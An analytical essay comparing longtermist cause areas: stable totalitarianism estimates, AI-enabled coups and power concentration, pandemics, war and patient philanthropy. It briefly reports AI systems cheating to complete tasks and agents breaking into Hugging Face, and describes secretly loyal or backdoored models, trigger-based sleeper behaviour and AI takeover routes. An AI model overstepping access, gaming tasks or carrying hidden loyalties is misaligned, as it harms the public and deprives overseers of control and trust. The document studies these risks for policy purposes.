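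Dictators have tried to avoid the problem of succession by extending their lives. Kim Il-Sung paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan, spent millions of dollars of public money on life extension efforts, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Handing control to an AI successor would be another way to solve the problem, provided that technicians could keep its goals from changing.

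Regimes that survived one of these forces have still had to face the others. The Soviet Union survived invasion, for instance, but still had to find a successor to Stalin. AI could weaken all three forces at once. A dictator with a large lead in AI could keep foreign armies away, watch everyone at home and leave a machine in charge. He would also escape Caplan's dilemma, because he could isolate his future officials without falling behind anyone.

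That would still be difficult. The regime would have to prevent every serious challenge for centuries, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because one successful challenge would be enough to end it.

### Clare's calculation

Clare estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. *Stable totalitarianism*, the copy of his profile on the EA Forum, lists them:

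1. There is a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself.
2. If so, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries.
3. If someone tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125. 80,000 Hours rounds this to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, and invites readers to substitute their own numbers.

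The second probability looks too low. Clare himself reports that V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens can't vote for their leaders or legislators. If rulers could use AI to make their power permanent, a 75% chance that none of them would try seems too high. The third probability is the hardest to estimate because no attempt has ever come close to succeeding.

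Small changes to these inputs make a large difference.

| Inputs | Risk over the next century |
|---|---|
| Clare's figures | 0.3% |
| 75% chance that someone tries | 0.9% |
| 20% chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.25% |
| Both changes | 3.75% |
| 1% chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.06% |

Someone who raises the second input may have good reason to lower the third, because if many rulers try, some will be incompetent or control small countries, and the average attempt will be less likely to work. But the calculation depends on the chance that at least one ruler succeeds, and adding weaker contenders can't by itself lower that chance.

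Clare's estimate is closer to Caplan's than it seems. If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk per century would be about 0.5%, less than twice Clare's figure. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, since Caplan expects any world government to take centuries to form. Clare puts more of the danger in the near future because he expects AI to arrive soon. Their definitions differ too, because Caplan counts only governments that rule the whole world.

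The 2022 profile overstated its disagreement with Caplan. His 5% was the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts a thousand years, but the profile described it as the chance of *perpetual* totalitarianism and called the true risk "much lower", on the grounds that most long-lasting regimes would eventually end.

### How one revision raised the estimate a hundredfold

The first version of Clare's calculation gave a very different estimate, about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely. David Althaus, who studies the dangers of malevolent and fanatical leaders, quoted that figure in an EA Forum response to the profile. Another reader quoted the original inputs, so readers can see what changed.

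| Step | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10% that someone invents AI that gives its controller a decisive edge | 25% that technology makes entrenchment possible |
| Attempt | 3% that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25% that a leader or group tries to entrench their rule |
| Success | 1% that the state entrenches its rule perpetually | 5% that they gain a decisive advantage and entrench their rule |
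| Result | 0.003%, about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, about 1 in 330 |

Clare raised the first input by a factor of 2.5, the second by about 8 and the third by 5, which together make the result about a hundred times higher. The second input rose most, partly because it now describes a different event. It originally covered a totalitarian state winning the race to build AI, or the winner becoming totalitarian. It now covers any leader or group attempting totalitarian lock-in.

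The reader who quoted the inputs had asked why the regime couldn't begin as a democracy or even a company, whether it needed a decisive lead in AI from the start, and what justified the 1%. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. The revised text includes a democratic leader who uses AI to dismantle democracy, and a government that buys, copies or steals the technology after someone else invents it. The article still offers little evidence for its estimate, now 5%, beyond a general judgment that success would be difficult.

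In 80,000 Hours' August 2024 newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI*, Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%", which fits 1 in 30,000 better than 1 in 330.

The revision matters a lot for the ranking. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for a set of outcomes somewhat broader than AI takeover. If takeover itself has a 5% chance, it is about 1,500 times as likely as stable totalitarianism on Clare's first estimate, but only 16 times as likely on his second. A factor of 16 is a small difference by 80,000 Hours' standards, and Clare's estimate rose by a factor of about 100 after one round of comments.

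He may well have been right to change it, because the first version left out several ways a tyranny could begin. But the 0.3% follows roughly from three judgments, and another reasonable person could easily reach 0.05% or 3%, so the donor shouldn't treat it as a settled measurement.

### Controlling part of the future

Althaus had two objections that the higher figure doesn't fully account for. Clare expects the rest of the world to resist a rising totalitarian superpower, since its victory would be bad for everyone else. Althaus points out that autocracies often cooperate. Germany, Italy and Japan did so before and during the Second World War, and he thinks Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea have now formed a loose alliance. If so, some of the governments that could stop a would-be world dictator might help him instead.

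Another forum user replied that today's partners share no ideology and work together only while it suits them. The countries that won the Second World War soon split into hostile blocs. Althaus agreed that the alliance is loose, but thought shared hatred of Western democratic principles could hold it together for as long as Western democracies remain influential. Even if he is right, this doesn't make permanent world domination easy. Autocrats don't want to be ruled by someone else any more than democrats do, so allies who help a dictator defeat democracies would have good reason to turn on him once he threatened to dominate them. The objection is more convincing for regimes that don't try to conquer everyone.

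Althaus's second objection concerns those regimes. He agrees that a totalitarian government is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. But he thinks a totalitarian or fanatical regime is considerably more likely to control a substantial part of it permanently, with a probability perhaps above 1%. He roughly estimates that autocracies account for 20–25% of the world economy. If they never reformed and kept that share, they would control a similar share of the future. Whether they could keep it would depend on how hard it is to attack a well-defended country and how much other countries would sacrifice to free its people.

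Clare accepts much of this. He thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over a single powerful country. But his calculation doesn't seem to cover that case, because its third step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, and a regime that only wants to keep what it has could do so without one.

To estimate roughly how much the omission could matter, suppose there is a 1% chance that a permanent tyranny controls a fifth of the future, and that the loss is proportional to its share. The expected loss is 1% × 20% = 0.2% of the future's value, two-thirds as much as in Clare's world-domination scenario. Adding the two gives 0.5%, which would strengthen the case for working on totalitarianism but not reverse the ranking, unless the chance of partial control is much higher than 1%. Althaus admits he hasn't thought much about the probability, so his figure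 is no firmer than Clare's.

### Openings for action, and who already works on it

In 2024, 80,000 Hours said it placed stable totalitarianism below its top priorities because a regime would have to get through several unlikely steps, and because it knew of fewer promising ways to help. It called the problem an "emerging challenge", meaning that it could be extremely pressing but its nature is unclear and people have barely begun to develop solutions.

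Most people can't do much about the forces that ended earlier regimes. A graduate is unlikely to decide a war or start a successful revolution, and trying could be dangerous. Clare suggests four more modest options:

- work on AI governance, so that no country can use AI to dominate the others
- research on ways for countries to cooperate against global risks without creating powers that a dictator could capture
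- technologies that protect individuals more than they help oppressors, such as encryption and cybersecurity tools
- work to protect democratic institutions

None of them is straightforward. A government could use the same cybersecurity tools to hide a dangerous AI project from other countries, and criminals also use encryption. Clare knows of little work on defensive technologies beyond an essay by the technologist Vitalik Buterin, so the donor has few places to send her money. Organisations that protect democracy could use it now, but they mostly work on current elections and rights, and nobody has shown how much this changes the odds of a regime that lasts for millennia.

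The low probability is a weaker reason not to work on the problem than it first appears. Clare puts the chance of success at only 5% partly because he expects governments and citizens to resist fiercely. If everyone relied on others to resist, the risk would be higher, so some of the value of working on the problem comes from making sure that resistance happens.

Neglectedness is even harder to estimate. In both profiles, 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full time on stable totalitarianism. Taken literally, this would make the problem infinitely neglected, because any spending is an infinite percentage increase on zero. A useful estimate has to include related work. Clare estimates that think tanks and research institutes spend $10–100 million a year on protecting democracy and similar aims, but he also considers counting part of NATO members' defence budgets, which totalled almost $1.2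 trillion in 2023.

| What counts as existing effort | Total per year | Increase from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Related think-tank work, low estimate | $10 million | 10% |
| Related think-tank work, high estimate | $100 million | 1% |
| High estimate plus 0.1% of NATO budgets | $1.3 billion | 0.08% |
| High estimate plus 1% of NATO budgets | $12.1 billion | 0.008% |

As a share of the total, an extra million dollars is more than a thousand times larger in the first row than in the last. If returns are logarithmic, its effect shrinks by the same factor, and counting even 1% of defence spending could move the problem far down the donor's list of priorities.

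Clare takes this argument seriously but doubts that the money is being spent on the right danger. He thinks almost none of the institutions involved are considering the worst possibility, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and makes it permanent. Some military spending may add to the risk by fuelling an arms race.

How much military spending to count as preventing totalitarianism should depend on how the tyranny would begin. NATO's armies deter a foreign dictator who wants to conquer the world, whether or not they are planning for AI. They offer little protection against an elected leader who uses AI to seize power at home, and he might use those same armies to do it. A donor who is mainly worried about conquest should assume that governments already spend a great deal to prevent it. If she is more worried about a democracy collapsing from within, the think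 tanks' $10–100 million is a better starting estimate of current spending.

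## The case for ranking human power grabs alongside AI takeover

In a 2024 profile, Clare listed an elected leader using AI to dismantle a democracy as one of several routes to tyranny, and the profile's 0.3% estimate counted only cases in which a regime gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. Since then, several researchers have made domestic power grabs their main concern. They worry that a few people in a company or government could use AI to gain power that nobody else can check, without having to conquer anyone. Some rank this risk alongside AI takeover, and a few rank it higher.

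### Ruling without other people's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that rulers will no longer need people's cooperation if AI systems can do those people's work. Today, a general who plans a coup needs soldiers to carry it out, and a president who ignores a court needs officials to go along with him. Those soldiers and officials can refuse, stall or warn somebody.

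80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile that draws largely on the paper, describes three ways this could happen. The developers of the most advanced AI could seize control through systems that businesses and governments have come to depend on. A military leader or a foreign government could gain command of a country's autonomous weapons. Or a political leader, elected or not, could use AI surveillance and policing to stop anyone from challenging him.

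Large projects have always needed a lot of people. According to Hadshar, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that even a billionaire can't easily turn money into labour, because some people won't do what he wants, very large organisations become inefficient, and raising more humans takes a long time. But he could make as many copies of an AI worker as his computers could run.

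Small forces have sometimes seized power without advanced AI. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. Hadshar suggests that armies may stand aside because they fear bloodshed, believe the plotters are popular, or don't understand what is happening until it is too late. Very capable AI might help plotters cause such confusion. But mature democracies almost never have coups, so we can learn little about the United States from past coups, and the worry there depends on AI making a coup more feasible.

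The plotters would also need to control the AI systems. Hadshar gives three ways to do this. A government might train its military systems to obey one official instead of the law. Somebody could hack them. Or a developer could give them a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public while serving one person. A secretly loyal system that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, and the loyalty might eventually reach systems the army uses.

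There is some evidence that secret loyalties are possible. Researchers at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until a trigger made them hostile, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. They weren't studying coups, though, and Hadshar describes the hidden objectives researchers have produced so far as very basic and easy to detect. Better auditing could keep such objectives easy to detect. Auditors might still fail if a company gave them too little access, or if its AI were much more sophisticated than theirs.

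Much of the argument for worrying about AI takeover also applies to human power grabs, because both require AI that can overpower a country's institutions. In a takeover, training fails and the system seeks power for itself, whereas a human power grab requires a system trained well enough to obey and someone who commands it and wants to rule. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups* noted that if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, alignment would seem to be working.

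Anyone who thinks AI could take over a country should also take seriously the possibility of a person using AI to do it. There is also far more historical evidence of people wanting to rule than of machines wanting to. But this doesn't make the two dangers equally likely. A ruler has to keep the AI obedient throughout, and some people would be reluctant to try if they thought it might turn on them. Seizing one government would also leave many important decisions to others. Hadshar thinks the path from there to control of the world's future could be long, though much shorter if the country were the United States or China and also led in AI.

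### Wealth and control of information

Hadshar's 2025 profile adds two routes that don't require anyone to seize power by force, one of which is economic. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, a similar share might go to the owners of AI systems.

This would also give governments less to gain from looking after people. Healthy, contented citizens work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, politicians would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters. Hadshar accepts that workers might move into jobs that complement AI, just as they moved into new jobs after earlier inventions, and that wages could rise for tasks only people can do. Her argument is much stronger if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything.

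In an extreme case, one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country that started with half of world output and grew by 10% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would hold 99% of output after about 70 years, or after about 20 years if it grew by 30%. These growth rates are invented, and the starting point is unrealistic, because no country now has more than a quarter of world GDP and no company has as much as 1%. The country would also have to give up some gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading for decades. Hadshar considers this possible, but only with a very determined and well-coordinated effort.

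A commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post in which Hadshar introduced her article, thought she had missed a better economic argument. People find it hard to coordinate, which limits how large an organisation can grow, but copies of one AI system might coordinate so easily that the largest organisation would always win. Hadshar doubted this because an economy run by identical systems could be less creative, and the same fault could affect all of them at once. She also thought economies of scale would put one group in charge only if its AI were much better than everyone else's, since many groups with equally good AI could each have the same advantages.

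Hadshar calls the remaining route epistemic interference, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together. A company might keep its best systems secret. Events might move so fast that only those with the best AI could follow them. People who rely on AI for advice could receive answers that subtly favour the company that built it, whether or not anybody intended this. Powerful groups could also run a separate persuasion campaign for each member of a legislature.

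Qureshi asked why people wouldn't simply distrust what an AI said about its owners. Hadshar replied that people have learned to trust plenty of what they read online. She agreed that if AI advice became bad enough, people might stop using it, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes. She worries more about subtle bias, especially its effect on journalists and judges who can no longer keep up without AI. This is the least developed part of her case. In her forum post, she wrote that it might be extremely important and have an early point of no return, but that she had found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen.

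The profile includes a fictional scenario in which the three routes combine. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. It later seeks to merge with a competitor, and the new company would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the proposal fails after the council's models predict economic collapse. By 2035, Apex and its partner could seize control openly, but they don't need to because their systems already draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news.

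There are good reasons to think power will stay more widely spread than this. Progress may be slow enough for competitors to catch up, and commercial competition could give everyone good AI. Almost everybody would lose if one small group seized power, including most people who are powerful today, so any attempt should meet a lot of opposition. Hadshar replies that people might not recognise the danger in time, and she doesn't expect everyone to become sensible once the stakes are clear.

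### Why the rating rose

80,000 Hours gave stable totalitarianism its middle rating, "sometimes recommended", in both 2022 and 2024. In 2025 it gave extreme power concentration its top rating, "highest priority". AI takeover remains its top-ranked problem. The two ratings apply to different problems, so the higher one doesn't by itself show that the organisation became much more worried about tyranny within a year.

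| | Stable totalitarianism (2024) | Extreme power concentration (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who rules | A totalitarian regime | Any small group of people |
| How others live | In complete, enforced subservience | Possibly in comfort, but without political influence |
| How long it lasts | Centuries or longer, by definition | Probably a very long time, but not by definition |
| Estimated probability | About 0.3% over a century | No overall figure |
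| People working on it directly | None known full time | A few dozen, fewer of them full time |
| Options for action | Fewer promising ones than for the top problems | Several concrete proposals, mostly untested |

The first three rows show a change of definition. A definition that includes cases such as a company quietly controlling a rich and peaceful country raises the probability, even without new evidence. It also lowers the average harm, because some of the added outcomes are milder.

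For instance, suppose extreme power concentration has a 4% chance of happening, a quarter of those cases are permanent tyrannies that destroy all of the future's value, and the rest destroy 20% of it. The expected loss is 1% × 100% + 3% × 20% = 1.6% of the future's value. Multiplying the broad definition's probability by the narrow definition's harm would give 4%, which is 2.5 times the correct figure.

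The evidence changed less. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worked out in detail how a small group might seize power, which makes the danger easier to assess but doesn't show that it is likely. Hadshar calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" but gives no overall probability, so the higher rating doesn't rest on a new estimate that the donor could compare with 0.3%.

The more useful change is that people now have specific proposals for reducing the risk. Hadshar suggests training AI systems to obey the law, auditing them for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers, giving legislatures and auditors access to the best systems, and writing contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither gains too much control. The graduate could start work on several of these now. Nobody yet knows how much of the problem they would solve, and Hadshar warns that some could backfire.

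She doesn't present the profile as a consensus view. In *New 80k problem profile*, she reports disagreement over whether to worry about one ruler or thousands, and whether a company's chief executive or a head of state is the bigger threat. Some people don't find the distinction between human and AI takeover meaningful, because either way most of the future's value is lost. One commenter, whose team at the funder Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) pays for career changes, thought the risk of human power grabs was equal to or greater than that of AI takeover, but gave no figures either. The commenter also wasn't sure that the traditional focus on misalignment had held up.

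### Why longtermists turned away from extinction

Hutchinson (2026) asked on the EA Forum, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* A decade earlier, people who cared about the very long run had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, but by 2026 they seemed much more interested in dangers that most people would survive, such as concentrated power. She talked to others about the reasons and found three that seemed substantive.

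Hutchinson wrote in May that alignment looks more promising than some people expected, and that another researcher may add less now that more people work on it. She also wrote that when an AI system's goals differ from ours, people can usually understand how, as when a system cheats to complete a task. If she is right, this affects both sides of the comparison, because AI that reliably follows instructions is less likely to take over and more useful to a person trying to seize power. But OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the donor should give this reason less weight than Hutchinson did.

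The second reason is the pace of progress. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to plan how to control it. If it took many decades, governments could adapt. At speeds in between, ambitious people may see what is coming and prepare before governments update the rules. This argument makes sense, but it is hard to say which speeds are dangerous.

Her third reason is American politics. She thinks the federal government is unusually opposed to AI safety laws, which could leave company executives with more power, and that it respects the separation of powers less than before. A later government could reverse both, so this reason matters most to people who expect very powerful AI soon.

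Hutchinson also found reasons people would have changed their minds even if the danger had not grown. The struggle over OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power in AI companies vivid, even to people who already expected it. Americans became more divided, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. As AI became a mainstream subject, people who care about the far future began to work with many who don't, and such a coalition is easier to unite against concentrated power than against extinction.

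In the discussion below her post, Jordan Arel suggested that people focused on extinction might have stopped calling themselves longtermists, which would change the group's average opinion without changing anybody's mind. He also credited MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought with promoting concern about the future's direction as well as humanity's survival. Hadshar works at Forethought too, so the donor shouldn't treat MacAskill's and Hadshar's views as fully independent.

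Hutchinson's reply to a commenter helps separate good reasons from fashion. The commenter had argued that survivors could still miss most of the future's possible value. She replied that this argument had been around since the late 2010s, so people who already knew it had less reason to change their minds than if they had learned something new about alignment. By that standard, her three substantive reasons count for more than the growing readership of old essays. She ended up somewhat more concerned about dangers other than extinction, but she still wasn't sure they were comparable to it, and she suspected she was following the mood of the people around her.

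MacAskill replied the next day that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He thinks that if humans lose control to AI, the chance that they survive past 2100 is more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. A ruling AI would need almost no resources to keep some people alive, since our whole civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. He expects that AI systems would settle space even if everyone died. On this view, AI safety and preventing a human power grab are both about who guides the future.

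Other commenters disputed his odds. Tristan Katz thought the arguments that an AI takeover would lead to extinction were quite compelling, and another commenter thought a takeover would probably kill either under 5% of people or more than 95%. If they are right, an AI takeover would be worse for people alive today than most human power grabs. Its effect on the far future would still depend mainly on what the AI systems did with their power.

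### A survey of sixteen people

MacAskill also reported a survey he ran in February 2026 at the Existential Security Summit. He asked attendees to rank cause areas for a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after human-level AI, and biological risks came fifth.

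Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill gave "massive caveats" about the sample's size and probable selection bias. Respondents had come to a meeting on existential risk and then chosen to fill in his form. Even with a random sample, if 10 out of 16 people preferred one cause to another, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 82%.

The survey question was about where one more person should work. Someone could believe AI takeover is several times more important and still put power concentration first, because so few people work on it. The survey therefore doesn't show that attendees considered a human power grab more likely or more harmful.

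### What an extra dollar achieves

MacAskill argues that AI-enabled concentration of human power is neglected. He thinks the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to this problem. He sees the recent change in priorities partly as a correction.

If returns are logarithmic, a cause with importance *W* (including how solvable it is) and existing resources *R* does *W* × ln *R* of good in total, and an extra dollar adds *W* / *R*. If AI safety is five times as important as preventing power concentration and has 30 times the resources, an extra dollar for AI safety does 5/30, or one sixth, as much good as one for preventing power concentration.

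The 30 is near the middle of MacAskill's range on a logarithmic scale, but the 5 is invented. Other inputs change the answer. Each figure below is the value of an extra dollar spent on AI safety divided by the value of an extra dollar spent on preventing power concentration, so the dollar does more good in AI safety when the figure is above 1.

| AI safety's importance | 10 times the resources | 30 times | 100 times |
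|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as important | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 16 times | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 50 times | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The middle row uses the ratio between a 5% chance of takeover and Clare's estimate for stable totalitarianism, on the assumption that the two are equally bad and equally solvable. Even then, power concentration ranks higher in two of the three columns. None of these ratios reaches the factor of a hundred that 80,000 Hours wants before confidently ranking one problem above another.

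In the original example, the advantage would also disappear as funding grew. Once funding for preventing power concentration rose from 1 unit to 6, an extra dollar would do equal good in either cause. So even a donor who accepts all the inputs has no reason to want AI safety's funding to collapse. If she could divide all 31 units herself, she would give AI safety about 26.

Logarithmic returns are a poor assumption for a very small field, though. They imply that the first person is by far the most valuable, even though that person may have no colleagues, agreed questions or employer. The commenter from Coefficient wanted ten times as many people usefully working on the risk by 2027, but expected the first 50 to have a rough time because so much of the work still needs defining. A field with a few dozen people may not yet have reached diminishing returns.

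Suppose 25 people work on power concentration and 750 on AI safety, and that AI safety is still five times as important. In the slow-start version, each new person achieves more than the one before until a field reaches 50 people, after which returns are logarithmic. The table gives the good done in power concentration as a multiple of the good done in AI safety.

| Returns in power concentration | One extra person | Fifty extra people |
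|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic throughout | 6 | 3.4 |
| Slow start up to 50 people | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A slow start removes most of the advantage for the graduate, who would be one more person in an unformed field, but it weakens the donor's case less. At $200,000 each, her $10 million could pay 50 people for a year and get the field past its difficult stage, if she could find them, which may be harder than funding them. Hadshar says there aren't many jobs working directly on the problem, or projects yet to which she would confidently direct lots of people.

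MacAskill's ratio also leaves out everyone outside the two communities. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant round for AI-enabled power concentration. It was worth $4 million, though more funding was available privately. If $4 million were all the direct spending, a ratio of 30 would put AI safety at $120 million. If AI safety is five times as important, the causes would tie when power concentration had $24 million, so existing institutions would need to contribute only $20 million of relevant work to cancel power concentration's advantage.

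Clare's estimate for think tanks that protect democracy was $10–100 million a year. If only $10 million counted, an extra dollar would still do about 1.7 times as much good in preventing power concentration as in AI safety. If the full $100 million counted, an extra dollar would do about four times as much good in AI safety.

Probably not all of the work by existing institutions should count. Hadshar told Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not work against huge AI workforces. Strengthening whistleblower laws could help a lot, but training election observers does little about secret loyalties in military software. The same test applies to AI safety, because companies now have commercial reasons to keep their agents under control. If companies spent another $120 million on relevant work, the causes would tie at $48 million,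 and existing institutions would have to contribute $44 million to cancel the lead.

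## The case for other candidates: pandemics, war, values and institutions

Instead of trying to prevent AI takeover or human power grabs, the donor could spend her $10 million on preventing pandemics or wars, or on changing what people value and how they govern themselves. Several researchers think at least one of these options belongs in the comparison, though they disagree about which.

### Asteroids and pandemics

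Greaves and MacAskill apply the method from their AI calculation to two other dangers. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume an impact would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, which makes the risk of extinction about 1 in 15 billion. With enough warning, people could try to deflect the asteroid or stock bunkers with food, and they assume this would remove 5% of the risk. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion.

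The risk from pandemics is harder to estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three methods to estimate the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity within a century, and the results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method that gave the highest estimate, which has acknowledged flaws, and take the geometric mean of the other two, 1 in 22,000. On a conservative estimate, spending $250 billion to strengthen healthcare systems would remove at least 1% of that risk.

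| | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the next century | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of the work | $1.2 billion | $250 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Equivalent lives saved per $100, main estimate | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| Low estimate | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
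| Restricted estimate | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both save more than that on the main and low estimates of future population. On the restricted estimate, pandemic preparedness saves slightly fewer lives per $100 than bednets, and asteroid detection saves far fewer.

Asteroids are the best-measured danger and have the lowest figure, partly because of work astronomers have already done. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it saved the equivalent of 500 million lives per $100, well over a thousand times as many as further searching would. The survey gave astronomers good evidence about the risk and also took the cheapest opportunity to reduce it. Researchers can't survey the goals of AI systems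 that don't exist yet, so they have no comparable way to show that the risk from AI is tiny, if it is.

Reducing pandemic risk is estimated to be 5,000 times less cost-effective than reducing AI risk, mostly because of the assumed costs. The assumed risk from AI is only about 22 times higher. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that $1 billion removes as large a share of the AI risk as $250 billion removes of the pandemic risk. The $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected costs and pays for general healthcare, whereas the $1 billion pays for carefully targeted work.

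If $1 billion of equally targeted work on engineered viruses also removed 1% of the risk, AI's lead would shrink to a factor of 22, which 80,000 Hours would consider close. With the discarded 1 in 50 estimate, pandemics would instead lead by a factor of 20. Nobody has shown that prevention is this cheap for either pandemics or AI. The donor can't do the same check for tyranny, because Greaves and MacAskill don't estimate what preventing it would cost.

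### War and other indirect routes

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) surveys other ways to improve the far future. Its main test is whether an option's expected benefits for the far future exceed the near-term benefits of something like bednets. This test is easier than the donor's, because an option could pass it and still do much less good than AI safety.

Some options reduce existential risk indirectly. Preventing war between great powers would make nuclear catastrophe less likely. People could work towards this by calming regional conflicts before larger countries join in, or by supporting cultural exchange to increase public opposition to war. Protecting democracy in the great powers could also help, since democracies are less likely to fight each other. Better education might help voters and officials understand dangerous technologies, and better forecasting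 might give them more time to prepare.

Most of these goals also benefit people alive today, so governments and charities already pursue them, and one more donor may not add much. Greaves and Tarsney name forecasting and poor countries' health systems as exceptions. More than half of countries have health systems below the minimum in the International Health Regulations. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced that, on most estimates of pandemic risk, bringing them all up to standard would save more lives per dollar than bednets, even if one counts only the lives it would save by preventing extinction.

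80,000 Hours similarly considers preventing war between great powers one of the best ways to improve the long-term future, but less pressing than its top problems because it seems less neglected and harder to solve (*Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*). A graduate could specialise in US-China relations, which might help prevent misunderstandings in a crisis. Success could also reduce the pressure on both governments to rush dangerous technology. The donor has less to offer, since her $10 million is tiny compared with what governments already spend on defence and diplomacy.

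### Patience, growth and space

A patient philanthropist invests her money and leaves it for later altruists to spend. A dollar will probably do less good as the world gets richer, but investments may grow fast enough to more than make up for this. Suppose she invests $10 million and earns 5% a year after inflation for a century, while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2% a year. The fund would reach $1.3 billion and do about 18 times as much good as the money would today. If there were also a 1% chance each year that somebody seized or misused the fund, it would do just under 7 times as much good in expectation.

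Greaves and Tarsney find it very plausible that philanthropists should save more for the long run, given how few do so now. But saving is a poor plan for a donor who worries mainly about AI. If AI systems or a dictator take permanent control within thirty years, a fund that pays out in a hundred will be too late to stop them.

The economist Tyler Cowen recommends faster economic growth because it would make every later generation better off, possibly for millions of years. Greaves and Tarsney doubt this. More money eventually stops making people much happier, and the Earth can support only so many people, so total welfare will probably level off. If faster growth brings that plateau forward by ten years, people gain roughly ten years of better lives, however long the plateau lasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that growth would also shorten the period in which new technologies threaten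 humanity. But faster growth could also bring powerful AI sooner, before the governments and companies in charge of it have developed better values.

Growth might matter more if it leads to earlier space settlement. Because the universe is expanding, the number of galaxies humanity can reach falls every year. An earlier start would therefore permanently raise the limit on how large civilisation can become. Greaves and Tarsney consider space settlement and patient philanthropy the most plausible options outside risk reduction. Governments could speed up settlement by funding new propulsion systems or bases on the Moon and Mars. Whether the donor should want earlier settlement depends on who would be doing it, because a tyranny that reached more galaxies would do more harm.

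### Values and institutions

Greaves and Tarsney are much less certain about trying to improve moral values or political institutions permanently. In their example, humanity could still settle permanently into liberal democracy, totalitarian surveillance states, or rule by exploitative, almost feudal oligarchs. Promoting democracy now might then do enormous good by making the best of the three more likely.

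But huge numbers of talented people have tried for thousands of years to change values and institutions, often in opposite directions, so the donor's contribution may make little difference. It is also unclear what would make an improvement last. Extinction is permanent, but a later government can repeal a constitution, and people can abandon their grandparents' morals. Greaves and Tarsney add that any estimate of the benefits would depend on very subjective probabilities.

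The crowding objection applies to some of this work more than the rest. Many people campaign for democracy, but very few check military AI for secret loyalties. The objection about persistence also seems weaker for preventing tyranny than for making democracy permanent. A dictator with an AI police force and an AI successor would have a way to stay in power, as Greaves herself wrote with MacAskill in 2021. To prevent that, democracy only has to survive the period in which somebody could use AI to end it for good, rather than last for a million years.

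Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, are more optimistic about institutions. They argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals, and explore the view that people should give significant weight to very long-term effects when evaluating institutions. This could help a legislature design an AI regulator, but a donor would still have to find a way to influence the legislature.

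### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that would make most work on values and institutions a lower priority. Under Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects this rule.

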